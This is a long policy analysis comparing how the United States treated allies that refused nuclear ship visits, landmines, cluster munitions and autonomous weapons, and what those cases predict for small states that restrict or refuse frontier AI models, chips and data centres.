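The seven could pursue their proposal outside the Geneva talks, as the landmine campaigners did, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, as Austria did over nuclear weapons. Critics say such a treaty would mainly bind countries that were not going to build these weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel have opposed binding rules, and China, which abstained on Austria's resolutions, would probably also stay out. In a war, allies that joined would be bound by limits their enemy had not accepted.

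Supporters of a treaty point to the landmine ban, whose stigma seems to have restrained even the United States. A treaty would also define autonomous weapons, giving investors, exporters and courts a standard to apply. It could come before the weapons are common. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but that no army had deployed them widely.

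The comparison with landmines works less well than supporters suggest. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, and a government that thinks autonomy will decide the next war will tolerate a good deal of criticism. Autonomy is also much harder to detect than a mine. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were in Libya in 2020 and were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had itself selected a human target. If investigators cannot tell whether a person approved a strike, they cannot easily shame the army that carried it out.

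Supporters can better answer doubts about verification when the proposed rule is simple. A ban on weapons designed to hunt people would let investigators examine what a manufacturer built and advertised, without having to reconstruct each attack. They would still miss an army that secretly changed the software. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, but the major powers took part in negotiating it and had not yet come to depend on the weapon.

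### The view from Russia's border

Small states no longer all agree on this question. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and loses many drones to jamming, so it has an obvious interest in weapons that can finish an attack without a pilot. One operator might also launch several at once. Finland and Poland make a similar argument for landmines. Ukraine signed the principles in Spain, which do not prevent it from developing such weapons.

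Poland was the only country on NATO's eastern border with Russia to abstain on Austria's resolution in 2025, the year it decided to leave the landmine ban. Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also left the ban, neither abstained nor voted against the resolution. This is weak evidence of what treaty they would sign, because the resolution placed no demands on their armies.

Under a two-tier treaty, drones that search for tanks, radar stations or other drones could remain legal within limits on time and area, and these are the uses a frontline government can most easily defend in public. But both armies in Ukraine also use drones to hunt individual soldiers, so the proposed ban on weapons that target people is the clause most likely to divide Russia's neighbours from Austria and Ireland.

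## What made refusal cheap or costly across the cases

None of the governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons seems to have lost anything by calling for one, while New Zealand has gone without its American security guarantee for forty years. The table compares these outcomes with the others. It omits Norway's Kongsberg affair because a company secretly broke export rules that the government never refused. "None found" means that no penalty has come to light.

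| Who refused what | Heaviest cost | How long it lasted | Home effect | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand: nuclear ship visits, from 1985 | American security guarantee | Since August 1986 | Ban held | No ally copied it |
| Denmark: unquestioned ship visits, 1988 | Warnings | Under two months | Old ban stayed, letter to captains dropped | Slight at most |
| Palau: American nuclear rights, 1983–93 | Compact aid withheld | About eight years | Ban stayed, with a waiver for the United States | None |
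| NATO members: landmines, from 1997 | None found | – | Held, until five neighbours of Russia left | Strong: few sellers, American restraint |
| American allies: cluster munitions, from 2008 | None found | – | Held, with room for joint operations; Lithuania left | Moderate: some producers stopped |
| Austria: nuclear weapons, from 2017 | None found | – | Held | Slight |
| Sweden: planned to join the nuclear ban, 2017–19 | Warnings about defence cooperation | About two years | Gave up | None |
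| Switzerland, Sweden and Austria: joining the embargo on the East, 1949–94 | American goods and licences held back | Months to years | Stayed out formally, largely complied | Slight |
| Switzerland: passing its arms to Ukraine, 2022–26 | Lost orders, amount unknown | Since 2022 | Voters loosened the law | Customers found other suppliers |
| Netherlands: full American limits on chip machines, from 2019 | American control of two Dutch models | Eleven months | Partly held | An exemption from later American rules |
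| Austria, New Zealand and others: voluntary rules on autonomous weapons, from 2023 | None found | – | Held | Large votes, no treaty |

In six of the eleven rows, the stronger partner reportedly took nothing away, though it warned Denmark and Sweden. Refusal has mostly had minor consequences. Four things might explain the exceptions: how much the refusal hampers the ally's forces, how much the ally fears that others will follow, how far the small state depends on something only the ally supplies, and whether it refuses alone.

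### Harm to the ally's operations

Refusals that took nothing from American forces, such as Austria's ratification of the nuclear ban and the votes on autonomous weapons, brought no penalty. The cluster munition treaty nearly belongs in this group, because Article 21 let joint operations continue. Refusals that could limit American operations drew pressure. Swedish membership of the nuclear ban might have complicated exercises and reinforcement plans, and Sweden received a warning. Palau was withholding rights that American planners wanted in reserve. The embargo and the Dutch machines also fit this pattern if operations include keeping technology from an adversary, since Austrian middlemen or ASML could have undone the policy.

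The rest of the table does not fit this pattern well. Pentagon officials called the New Zealand port calls militarily unimportant, yet New Zealand lost the most. Norway made the United States remove its landmines and lost nothing. Denmark lies at the entrance to the Baltic, where American warships had far more to do than in Wellington, but it received only warnings. The Swiss refusal in 2022 kept ammunition from an army at war, which did more immediate harm than any other refusal in the table, and Germany responded by setting up its own production line. The harm a refusal did therefore does not reliably predict how much the refusing state lost.

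### Fear of imitators

The fear that other allies would follow explains New Zealand much better, since Secretary of State George Shultz gave it to Reagan as a reason for acting. It also fits Sweden, since American officials had worried in print about allies and partners joining the nuclear ban. In the embargo cases, the worry was that firms in NATO countries would demand the same freedom to sell. Washington also needed Japan to limit its chip tool exports, and a Dutch exception would have given Japan a reason to ask for one. This fear gave Washington little reason to punish anyone over landmines, cluster munitions or autonomous weapons, because the idea of refusing them had already spread.

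Austria is the hardest case to explain by fear of imitators. It organised the conference and the pledge that helped to spread the nuclear ban, so it was the government in the table most likely to inspire others, yet it lost nothing. Nor is that fear needed to explain Palau, where the aid came with an agreement that voters had not approved, or the Swiss ammunition case. Denmark fits only partly. Washington did worry about its ship visits everywhere, but the Danish government was on its side, and a real penalty would have hurt the ministers who were trying to help.

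This explanation is also hard to disprove, because almost any punishment looks like a deterrent afterwards. Shultz's memo is public, but nobody outside government has seen an equivalent document for most of the other cases. The same fear also led Shultz to limit the punishment.

### Dependence

States that depended more on the United States were not always penalized more for refusing. The neutral states needed American components they could not get elsewhere, and Washington withheld those components. Palau needed American money, Sweden was counting on American help in a war, and ASML buys its light sources in San Diego. Austria in 2018 depended on the United States for much less and suffered no penalty. But the NATO members that banned landmines and cluster munitions also suffered none, though they depended on American protection more than anyone. The same was true of Belgium when it joined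 the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Swiss arms makers lost orders even though they had many buyers and did not depend on any one of them.

New Zealand is the most instructive exception, because Washington left its vulnerable farm exports alone and withdrew a security guarantee that its government did not value. In a 2007 article, the political scientist David Lake found that states under a stronger state's authority spend significantly less of their national income on defence, apparently trading some sovereignty for protection. On that reasoning, a country that loses its protector should have to spend more, but New Zealand's defence spending fell as a share of national income in the decade after it lost the guarantee. The end of the Cold War explains some of the fall, and Australia was still next door. Even so, New Zealand evidently saw no need to spend more on defence to replace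 the guarantee.

Dependence is therefore a poor predictor of whether an ally will punish a refusal, but a much better predictor of whether the small state gives way. Sweden dropped its plan to sign, Palau granted the waiver, and the neutrals wrote American conditions into their own rules. Denmark, which relied on allied reinforcements, softened its letter within weeks. New Zealand, which had no enemy nearby and kept its export markets, has maintained its ban for four decades.

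### Refusing alone

Whether a state refused alone fits the outcomes in more cases than any other factor. New Zealand and Palau stood alone, Sweden would have been the only country in the region to sign, and each neutral state negotiated with Washington by itself. Switzerland was alone in blocking the Gepard ammunition. The large groups of states that banned landmines and cluster munitions, or that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, went unpunished. The Dutch case fell in between, both in isolation, since Japan was under similar pressure, and in outcome. Denmark was the only state that refused alone and faced nothing worse than warnings.

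For a country under American protection, refusing alongside others is safer only if the others are under American protection too. Sweden would have joined a treaty that 122 countries had voted for, but few of them had close military ties with the United States, and none was in NATO.

A serious objection to reading this as cause and effect is that governments may find it easy to gather a large group only when the ally does not care much. If so, the ally's indifference explains both the size of the group and its mild treatment, and a small state that recruits partners for a refusal the ally does care about will get less protection than the table implies. Comparing New Zealand with the landmine signatories helps to separate the effect of numbers from the effect of the ally's indifference.

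### New Zealand and the landmine signatories

In both cases the stronger ally was the United States, and the refusers were democracies that wanted to keep the alliance. The Cold War was at its height in 1985 and over by 1997, but that does not fully explain why the United States treated them differently. In 1997, when fourteen NATO members signed the landmine ban, the Clinton administration still would not let American forces exercise with New Zealand. Punishments tend to outlast their reasons, because a leader who lifts one risks looking weak. That may explain some of the delay, but not why President Clinton did nothing to the fourteen.

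Location explains Norway's case much better than Portugal's or Canada's. The United States would have protected all three in its own interest, but Portugal and Canada faced no Soviet army even in the 1980s. The form of the alliance probably mattered as well. ANZUS had three members, so Washington could suspend its promise of defense to one and keep its promise to the other. NATO's promise is collective, and dropping one member would have frightened the rest.

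The two refusals also differed in what they required of the United States. New Zealand's ban conflicted with the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a ship carried nuclear weapons. The Navy applied that policy in every port it visited, so a concession to New Zealand would have affected its visits to ports such as Yokosuka and Copenhagen. The landmine treaty did not conflict with any such worldwide practice, and it concerned a weapon that American forces hardly used.

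Norway trusted visiting navies to respect its nuclear ban but insisted that the United States remove its landmines, and Washington accepted both decisions. Washington's reaction to Denmark's letter suggests it would have been less accepting if Norway had been as strict about ships as it was about mines.

Belgium's case suggests that acting alone was not enough to bring punishment. It outlawed landmines on its own two years before the treaty banning them, and there is no sign that Washington punished it. The Netherlands went alone to the nuclear ban talks and also faced no known penalty, but its attendance changed nothing for American forces. New Zealand acted alone too, but it refused something that American strategy relied on in many countries at once. That combination seems to explain why it was penalized so heavily.

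No large group of allies has refused something as important to the United States as port access for its nuclear-armed ships. If fourteen NATO members had banned those ships in 1985, the United States could hardly have suspended them all, as it did New Zealand, and might have changed its navy's rules. The nuclear ban treaty was the closest opportunity, but the United States warned NATO members against it and none joined. Refusing as a group might protect allies even on an issue this important, but there is no evidence either way.

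### What research finds about punishing allies

Most research on friction inside alliances deals with military spending. Brian Blankenship, a political scientist who studied how the United States presses its allies to spend more, argues in The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* that scholars overestimate how much protectors want to push. Washington could often extract more from an ally but may not be willing to accept the risks. This fits the record on weapons fairly well, and would explain why the United States treated Norway and Denmark, whose loss would have been dangerous, more gently than New Zealand.

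American voters appear to be less cautious than their officials. Kiratli (2025), in *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion*, ran an experiment in December 2024 with 1,502 Americans. Each read five descriptions of an invented ally that had crossed the United States, for example by spending too little on defence, buying Russian and Chinese weapons or breaking American sanctions. The descriptions and the American response varied at random, and people rated the response from 0 to 10. Doing nothing scored 4.77. Cutting military support raised the score most, by 1.62 points. Economic penalties raised it almost as much, and public criticism raised it less. Ending the alliance was the least popular punishment, though people still preferred it to doing nothing.

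Reagan cut military cooperation with New Zealand heavily without a complete break, which looks much like what these respondents wanted. But Shultz ruled out economic sanctions, their second most popular option, and Washington has not used trade penalties against any allied government in the table for refusing a weapon. Washington's restraint on trade seems to have come from officials.

Kiratli also found that neither a formal treaty nor the ally's military strength made a significant difference to which punishments people approved. Whether the ally was a democracy had a modest effect, with approval for ending the alliance 0.56 points higher when the ally was authoritarian. Since nearly every refuser in the table was a democracy, this could help explain why most faced little punishment, but not why New Zealand faced more. None of Kiratli's hypothetical allies banned a weapon or closed a port,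 and respondents might feel quite differently about a country that rejects landmines on principle than about one that buys Russian missiles.

Washington's campaign over the International Criminal Court offers a larger test, though it concerned a court and not a weapon. From 2002 the United States asked governments to sign agreements never to surrender Americans to the court. Congress passed a law that year cutting off military aid to members of the court that would not sign, but exempting NATO members and some other allies, including New Zealand. In July 2003 Washington suspended aid to about 35 countries. *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Kelley, 2007) examines who signed and who refused. American power and the threat to military aid explain only part of the pattern, because some governments valued the court or took their commitment to it seriously.

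Dozens of countries refused together, and those without an exemption still lost aid, which suggests that numbers alone don't protect. Washington risked little by cutting a small training grant to a poor country, at least until American commanders complained that they were losing influence in Latin America, and Congress dropped the restrictions between 2006 and 2008. Allies with bases or armies that Washington wanted never faced the penalty. A weak state that isn't a close ally can probably expect harsher treatment than most of the countries in the table received.

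### Why some bans changed other states

How much a state lost by refusing had little to do with how much it influenced others. New Zealand lost the most, and no ally followed its example. The landmine signatories lost nothing, yet they changed the behaviour of armies that never signed.

The number of supporting states cannot be the main reason some refusals had more effect than others. More than half the world's states have signed or joined the nuclear ban, but no nuclear power has changed its forces because of it. Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed by large majorities but have not produced a treaty. The landmine ban had more members than either of the other treaties, but many joined after its effect was already visible, so its large membership was partly a result of its success.

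Campaigners needed a forum without vetoes to get strong texts, but the forum did nothing beyond that. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the consensus forum in Geneva after a single failure. When that article appeared, the campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed through two rounds of failed conferences over ten years, and it has since been through another. Groves and Bromund (2010), in *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington, argue that the way governments made the landmine treaty undermined responsible diplomacy and American sovereignty. They have a point about influence, since the main military powers have little reason to follow a text written without them. Those powers took part in negotiating the ban on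 blinding lasers in the consensus forum, and it has held. But the nuclear ban, which came from a majority vote, shows that a strong text does little when a weapon's owners think they need it.

Stigma and low military value are harder to separate. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* follows American landmine policy over 25 years and explains how shame can influence a government that never joins the ban treaty. Campaigners used the gap between what American officials said about civilian suffering and the landmines their forces kept in stock. To deflect criticism, each administration accepted a little more of the campaigners' description of the problem, but not the treaty. It then had to look for alternatives, which led to changes in doctrine and purchasing. By 2014 the United States had almost entirely adopted the ban, while its forces were still fighting abroad.

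If Bower is right, stigma lowers a weapon's military value over time, because an army that stops buying and practising with a weapon comes to need it less. A sceptic would say the army gave up something it would not have missed, and both can be true. Events since Washington lifted its limits in December 2025 offer only weak evidence. In March 2026 weapons experts reported that American aircraft had scattered mines near Shiraz in Iran, according to FCNL, the Quaker lobby group. They were anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows. That choice might reflect the old restraint, or the target may simply have been vehicles.

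Calmer international relations helped make the bans possible. Sweden, Norway and Switzerland were among the countries that proposed outlawing cluster warheads in 1974, during the Cold War, but the proposal failed. According to *Changing History?* (2017), a study of recent arms control, a landmine ban also seemed impossible less than a decade before governments agreed on one. But calmer relations are not enough to persuade a nuclear power to give up its weapons, and the 1990s passed without a nuclear ban.

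### The exits as a test

Abramson reports that the withdrawals from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. They are useful evidence because most of the conditions behind the ban had not changed. The treaty still had more than 160 members, mines still carried a strong stigma, and governments had negotiated the ban long before, in 1997. The threat had changed, and so had opinion about what mines could do against a Russian attack.

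Before the exits, every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty. Six of those 31 countries have a land border with Russia, counting its Kaliningrad territory. All of the six except Norway left, and the other 25 stayed. Doubts about American protection cannot fully explain the exits, because all 31 countries had cause to doubt it.

Lebanon joined during a war, which shows that danger alone does not undo a ban. Soldiers also have to believe the weapon would help against the enemy they face.

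Ukraine's case is worse for the treaty than any of the five. The campaigners' own monitoring project found that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines while still a member, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, all outside the treaty, had also used them recently. Ukraine broke the ban while under invasion, and the other members could do little except insist that the rules still applied.

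The mine ban's surviving effects are mostly material, above all the shortage of sellers. No member far from Russia has followed the five countries that left the treaty. Stigma seems to last longest where it has closed factories, because a parliament can leave a treaty faster than a country can rebuild an industry. The nuclear ban has lost no members, but that is weak evidence of strength because the countries most likely to leave it in a crisis never joined.

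### How much eleven cases can bear

Eleven rows are too few to test four explanations that overlap this much. The states that refused alone were often also the dependent ones, and the groups formed mostly around weapons that mattered less to Washington. The rows are also not independent, because many of the same governments and campaigners worked on successive treaties and copied what had worked before. The landmine ban's success therefore probably made the later attempts more likely. Rating an outside effect as "slight" or "moderate" is a judgement, and someone else might reasonably rate several of them differently.

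The United States was the stronger partner in ten of the eleven cases, so the pattern may reflect American habits, especially those of administrations that valued alliances for their own sake. France was much quicker than the United States to threaten New Zealand's butter exports. Russia and China might treat small partners that refuse their technology very differently.

The public record leaves out pressure and refusals that happened quietly. Kiratli notes that private pressure spares both governments embarrassment and so makes it easier for the weaker one to comply, so the most successful pressure is the least likely to reach the newspapers. States also hide refusals. *Understanding Contemporary Military Coalitions and Coalition Defection* describes how governments often abandon a military coalition without appearing to. Some entries in the table may also involve a secret exception, like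 Denmark's over Thule.

The outcomes of the newest cases could still change. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand eighteen months after New Zealand refused the Buchanan, and it has been voting against the resolutions on autonomous weapons for little more than a year.

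## What the cases predict for frontier AI

In most of the earlier cases, the refusing government knew roughly what its partner wanted. This is less clear with frontier AI, because the United States has written down its expectations only since December 2025, and some of them may exist only in a draft letter.

### Is there a norm to refuse?

At the international AI summit France hosted in Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments, including Canada, Germany, Japan, India and China, signed a declaration in favour of open, safe and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and warned foreign governments against tightening the rules on American technology companies. The British government thought the declaration was vague on global governance and did not adequately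 address national security.

The declaration imposed no obligations, and there is no sign that any American ally suffered for signing it. As with landmines, most American allies had agreed to something that the United States would not join.

Since then the United States has set out expectations of its own. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed at once, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the European Union had joined on 25 June. France had at first opposed the EU joining.

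The separate AI Opportunity Statement comes closer to a norm about AI itself. Its signatories, 35 by August, commit to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Reuters reported in August that the State Department has also drafted a letter to those 35 governments. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the draft treats signing Pax Silica as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan belongs to both that organisation and Pax Silica. The draft never mentions China, so it could also cover a purely European or Asian project. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send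 the letter.

Under the allied norm taking shape on frontier AI, partners should keep their supply chains within the American-led group and regulate lightly. The norm does not oblige them to use frontier models, in their armed forces or anywhere else.

### What small states hold

The strongest asset is chip-making equipment, and the Dutch case shows both its value and its limits. Other countries hold smaller pieces of the same supply chain. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of chips that move data with light, which draw on specialised firms in France, Israel, the United States and Sweden. Such advantages can weaken once a government uses them. When Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers.

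Energy and land for data centres are easier to replace. A company that cannot build in Norway can look at Sweden or the Gulf. Several small states have turned data centres away to protect their electricity grids. Singapore paused new construction from 2019 to 2022, the Netherlands halted permits for the largest data centres for nine months in 2022, and Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. The United States does not seem to have penalised any of them.

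Small states can also vote in the United Nations, where votes on military AI have produced large majorities but no treaty. They have talented people too, but many work for American companies, and their governments cannot order them home.

The last asset is the European market. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they train them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. A member state of five million people could never by itself impose such rules on an American company, and it can use the Union's rules only if it persuades the other members.

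### Chips that a country cannot buy

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is the most obvious thing for Washington to withhold. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three groups. Companies in eighteen favoured countries and territories could buy advanced AI chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country got a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, which it could double by signing an agreement with Washington. Orders of fewer than about 1,700 chips did not count towards the quota. The rule also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models.

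New Zealand and Ireland were on the favoured list, but Austria and Switzerland were not. Their past refusals do not explain the difference. New Zealand bars American nuclear-powered ships and, like Ireland and Austria, belongs to the nuclear ban treaty, which Switzerland has never joined. Poland, which hosts American troops, was also off the list, as were Portugal and the Baltic states. Ireland's large American data centres and New Zealand's close intelligence ties probably mattered more than their votes on weapons. The United States had also kept Austria waiting for export privileges in the 1980s.

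The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class.

Separate deals have since replaced it, beginning with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that same month. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. Small countries no longer have published quotas, and what they get depends on what they can offer. Pax Silica gives these deals a common framework but does not guarantee any number of chips.

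### Models and warnings

An American order can cut off access to a model within hours, whereas chips take months to deliver. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI. The supplier may raise prices, restrict supply when computing power is scarce, or cut the customer off. Buying from several suppliers helps with the first two, but countries cannot stockpile AI as they do oil, so a complete cutoff would do immediate harm. Leicht calls a cutoff a nuclear option because it would ruin the exporter's credibility for a long time.

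On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about what it considered a minor way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government later lifted the order.

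The order did not visibly drive partners away. The European Union signed Pax Silica thirteen days later, and nine other countries joined in the same week. These partners had presumably been negotiating already, and the order also affected American users, so it did not look like an attempt to punish allies. Still, Leicht's prediction about credibility looks too strong for a short cutoff.

Anthropic had already limited an earlier model because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also got access, that Anthropic offered the European Union access after talks, and that OpenAI gave the European Commission its own cyber model.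 Most other governments and central banks got neither model.

The third thing Washington can withhold is early warning. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and kept their methods secret. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain had already heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. European Union officials were trying to reassure the public with little reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised in Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). Bart Preneel, a Belgian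 cryptographer, expected Europe to get the most important details late.

The European Union had not refused anything. The difference between London and Brussels came from older intelligence ties, and New Zealand still benefits from those despite its nuclear ban. In June its cyber security agency, NCSC NZ, joined its American, British, Canadian and Australian counterparts in the Five Eyes group in a warning about frontier AI, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

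### An ally of five million people

Suppose a NATO member about the size of Norway passes a law that bars its armed forces from using frontier models. Its government argues that officers should not rely on advice that nobody can fully explain. The country keeps buying American aircraft and lets its hospitals and companies use whatever models they like. Two years later it also refuses permits for large data centres, including one that an American company had planned.

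| Kind of cost | After the military ban | After refusing data centres as well |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Intelligence and training | Some loss, mostly from the ban itself | No further loss |
| Arms and technology | Small at first, then growing | Possibly a lower priority for chips |
| Trade | None | A tariff threat is possible |
| Diplomatic access | Slight | Less influence in Pax Silica, or pressure to leave |

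NATO's security guarantee looks safe because it is collective and the ban would not stop any American ship or aircraft. Washington would have more reason to object if several allies copied the ban while NATO was basing its planning on American AI models.

Refusal would first disrupt joint work with allies. In 2025 NATO's operational command bought Maven, an American system that uses AI to combine battlefield information and help choose targets. An officer from the refusing country, posted to a NATO headquarters, would constantly see maps and lists that a model had helped to produce. Without a clause like Article 21 of the cluster munition convention, the officer might be unable to do the job. The country would probably add one to its law within a year or two.

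Intelligence raises a similar drafting problem. Norway's foreign intelligence service is part of its armed forces, so in a country organised that way, a law on "the armed forces" would also cover the people who receive allied warnings. If those warnings came through software that used an AI model, the law would cut the country off from them. That loss would not be a penalty, because the United States would not have withheld anything, though opponents of the law would surely call it one.

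Arms sales would follow the same pattern more slowly. Manufacturers are likely to put AI models into maintenance and planning software, and a small customer would have to pay for a version without them, if anyone offered one. The United States let New Zealand keep buying spare parts after 1986, but spare parts are much easier to sell separately than software.

The older cases may mislead on trade, because Washington has been much quicker to make trade threats on behalf of its technology companies than over weapons. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Refusing data centres could provoke a similar response if the refusal singled out American companies. If a government applied one rule to every large user of electricity, as Ireland more or less did, the refusal would look like ordinary planning.

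The refusal of data centres would probably last longer than the ban on military use. A government can see whether someone is building a data centre, and voters who dislike high electricity prices would support the refusal. If the country bordered Russia, the military ban would be at risk as soon as officers became convinced that frontier models helped Russian forces, just as the war in Ukraine changed Finnish and Polish opinion on mines.

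### Can middle powers steer frontier AI?

Most of the writing on this question is about "middle powers", a loose term for countries with some influence of their own, such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and the larger European states. The constraints they face will usually apply to smaller countries too.

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers cannot steer the development of frontier AI in the United States or China, and that trying does harm. Rules made abroad work best when few politicians are paying attention, because officials can agree on technical details, companies adapt, and the rules are hard to remove later. AI has become too prominent for that, and an American company that finds a European rule annoying can now ask its own government for help. Leicht expects little from the EU's AI Act if it becomes burdensome, and less from a campaign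 for global "red lines" at the United Nations, because no American government would let others dictate its AI policy.

On this view, the harm is political. Americans come to see AI safety as a foreign project, and voters in middle powers see their governments using scarce influence on a global cause. Leicht would prefer these governments to defend their countries against misuse, protect their economies and negotiate reliable access to American models. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

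The Brookings analysis is more optimistic about coalitions, but it also concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool money, industrial data and public purchasing to build AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and railways, where customers care who controls the system. It predicts American retaliation, possibly through chip licences, cloud contracts, security ties or tariffs on semiconductors. It estimates that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars and that the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions.

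Chatham House says a country can either align with a superpower, offering the superpower's companies data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, or coordinate with other middle powers. It favours coordination because alignment cannot guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It proposes modest steps, such as sharing threat information through the existing network of AI safety bodies and forming joint teams to respond to attacks. Liu argues more broadly for small coalitions in which each country supplies a component the others need, so that no member can easily coerce the rest.

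Leicht disagrees with Brookings and Chatham House less than it seems, because they mostly address different questions. Leicht writes mostly about whether a small or middle power can change what American and Chinese developers do, while Brookings and Chatham House write mostly about whether such a country can keep its own choices open. The weapons cases support Leicht on the first question, because frontier AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like landmines in how much its owners value it. They give Brookings and Chatham House some support on the second, because allies that refused together rarely suffered for it.

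The main disagreement is over whether a coalition would hold once Washington offered each member a separate deal. France's objection to Pax Silica did not last, which is a bad sign for a coalition. But the European Union got access to Mythos by negotiating as a bloc, when most governments outside it got none. Leicht also wants middle powers to negotiate jointly, using their hold on scarce supplies, but for access to American models rather than control over how companies build them. Brookings would not even threaten to withhold those supplies, because that would invite the confrontation it hopes to avoid. If joint bargaining works only for access, small states may get better terms for using frontier AI without any say over how it is developed.

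### Where the comparison breaks down

The US Navy decided where its ships went, but private companies build frontier models and decide who may use them. A small state can therefore negotiate directly with the developer, as the European Union did. A developer can also choose to stay out of a country. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulation. None of the five kinds of cost quite covers this, because no government took anything away.

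The companies may not be fully independent. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the US National Security Agency's control over unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of these models. An access agreement with an American developer therefore provides only as much access as Washington allows.

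Refusing frontier AI also means losing its benefits. New Zealand's hospitals and farms lost nothing when the Buchanan stayed away, but a country that rejected frontier models altogether would leave its companies competing against foreign rivals that used them, and would have weaker defences against criminals who used them. A ban limited to the armed forces avoids most of these losses. That limit is hard to keep, though, because a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws in an enemy's. Campaigners would also find it harder to stigmatise AI. They could make landmines shameful partly because few people had any use for them, whereas hundreds of millions were using Fable 5 when Washington stopped it.

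AI also changes faster than treaties are negotiated. The landmine treaty took fourteen months, which was very fast for diplomacy. In the eight months from April to December 2026, Anthropic released a model it considered too dangerous for the public, the US government cut off two others and then relented, and two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Leicht complains that the AI Act preserves the assumptions of 2023. A treaty that defined forbidden models by their size or training would probably be out of date before it took effect. A treaty that regulated uses, for example by requiring human approval of attacks, would last longer.

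Finally, AI models are harder to refuse than ships, which a minister can turn away from a harbour. A model can reach a country through any internet connection, and a ministry that buys planning software may not know which model it uses or whether the supplier has recently changed it. A government can refuse chips and data centres, but that doesn't keep the models out.

Governments can still act against a company that wants to operate legally. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over privacy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for users to object to the use of their data in training. The US government did not retaliate. Italy changed the terms of a product, which is more than most members of the nuclear ban treaty have achieved, but it did not change how OpenAI developed the next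 one.

### Five predictions

Each of these depends on a government doing something that has not yet happened, or has happened only once.

1. If an American ally bars frontier models from its own armed forces but lets its officers work with allies that use them, Washington will not publicly penalise it. The prediction fails if, within two years, American officials name the ban as their reason for cancelling exercises, holding back intelligence or delaying arms sales.

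2. If a single partner stops enforcing American chip controls, or stays in a Chinese-led AI organisation after Washington has publicly told it to leave, the penalty will come through chips and access to models. Any American defence promise will survive. Evidence against this would be a partner that kept its full access for two years after such a demand, or one that lost its guarantee. Kazakhstan may provide an early test of the first half. It has no American guarantee to lose, so it cannot test the second.

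3. If ten or more American allies jointly adopt a binding limit on military AI, such as human approval for every attack that a model proposes, Washington will not single out any of them for punishment. Nor will the limit change how American or Chinese companies train their models. A sanction against one member over the agreement would refute the first claim. The second would fail if a leading developer changed its training for all customers and gave the agreement as its reason.

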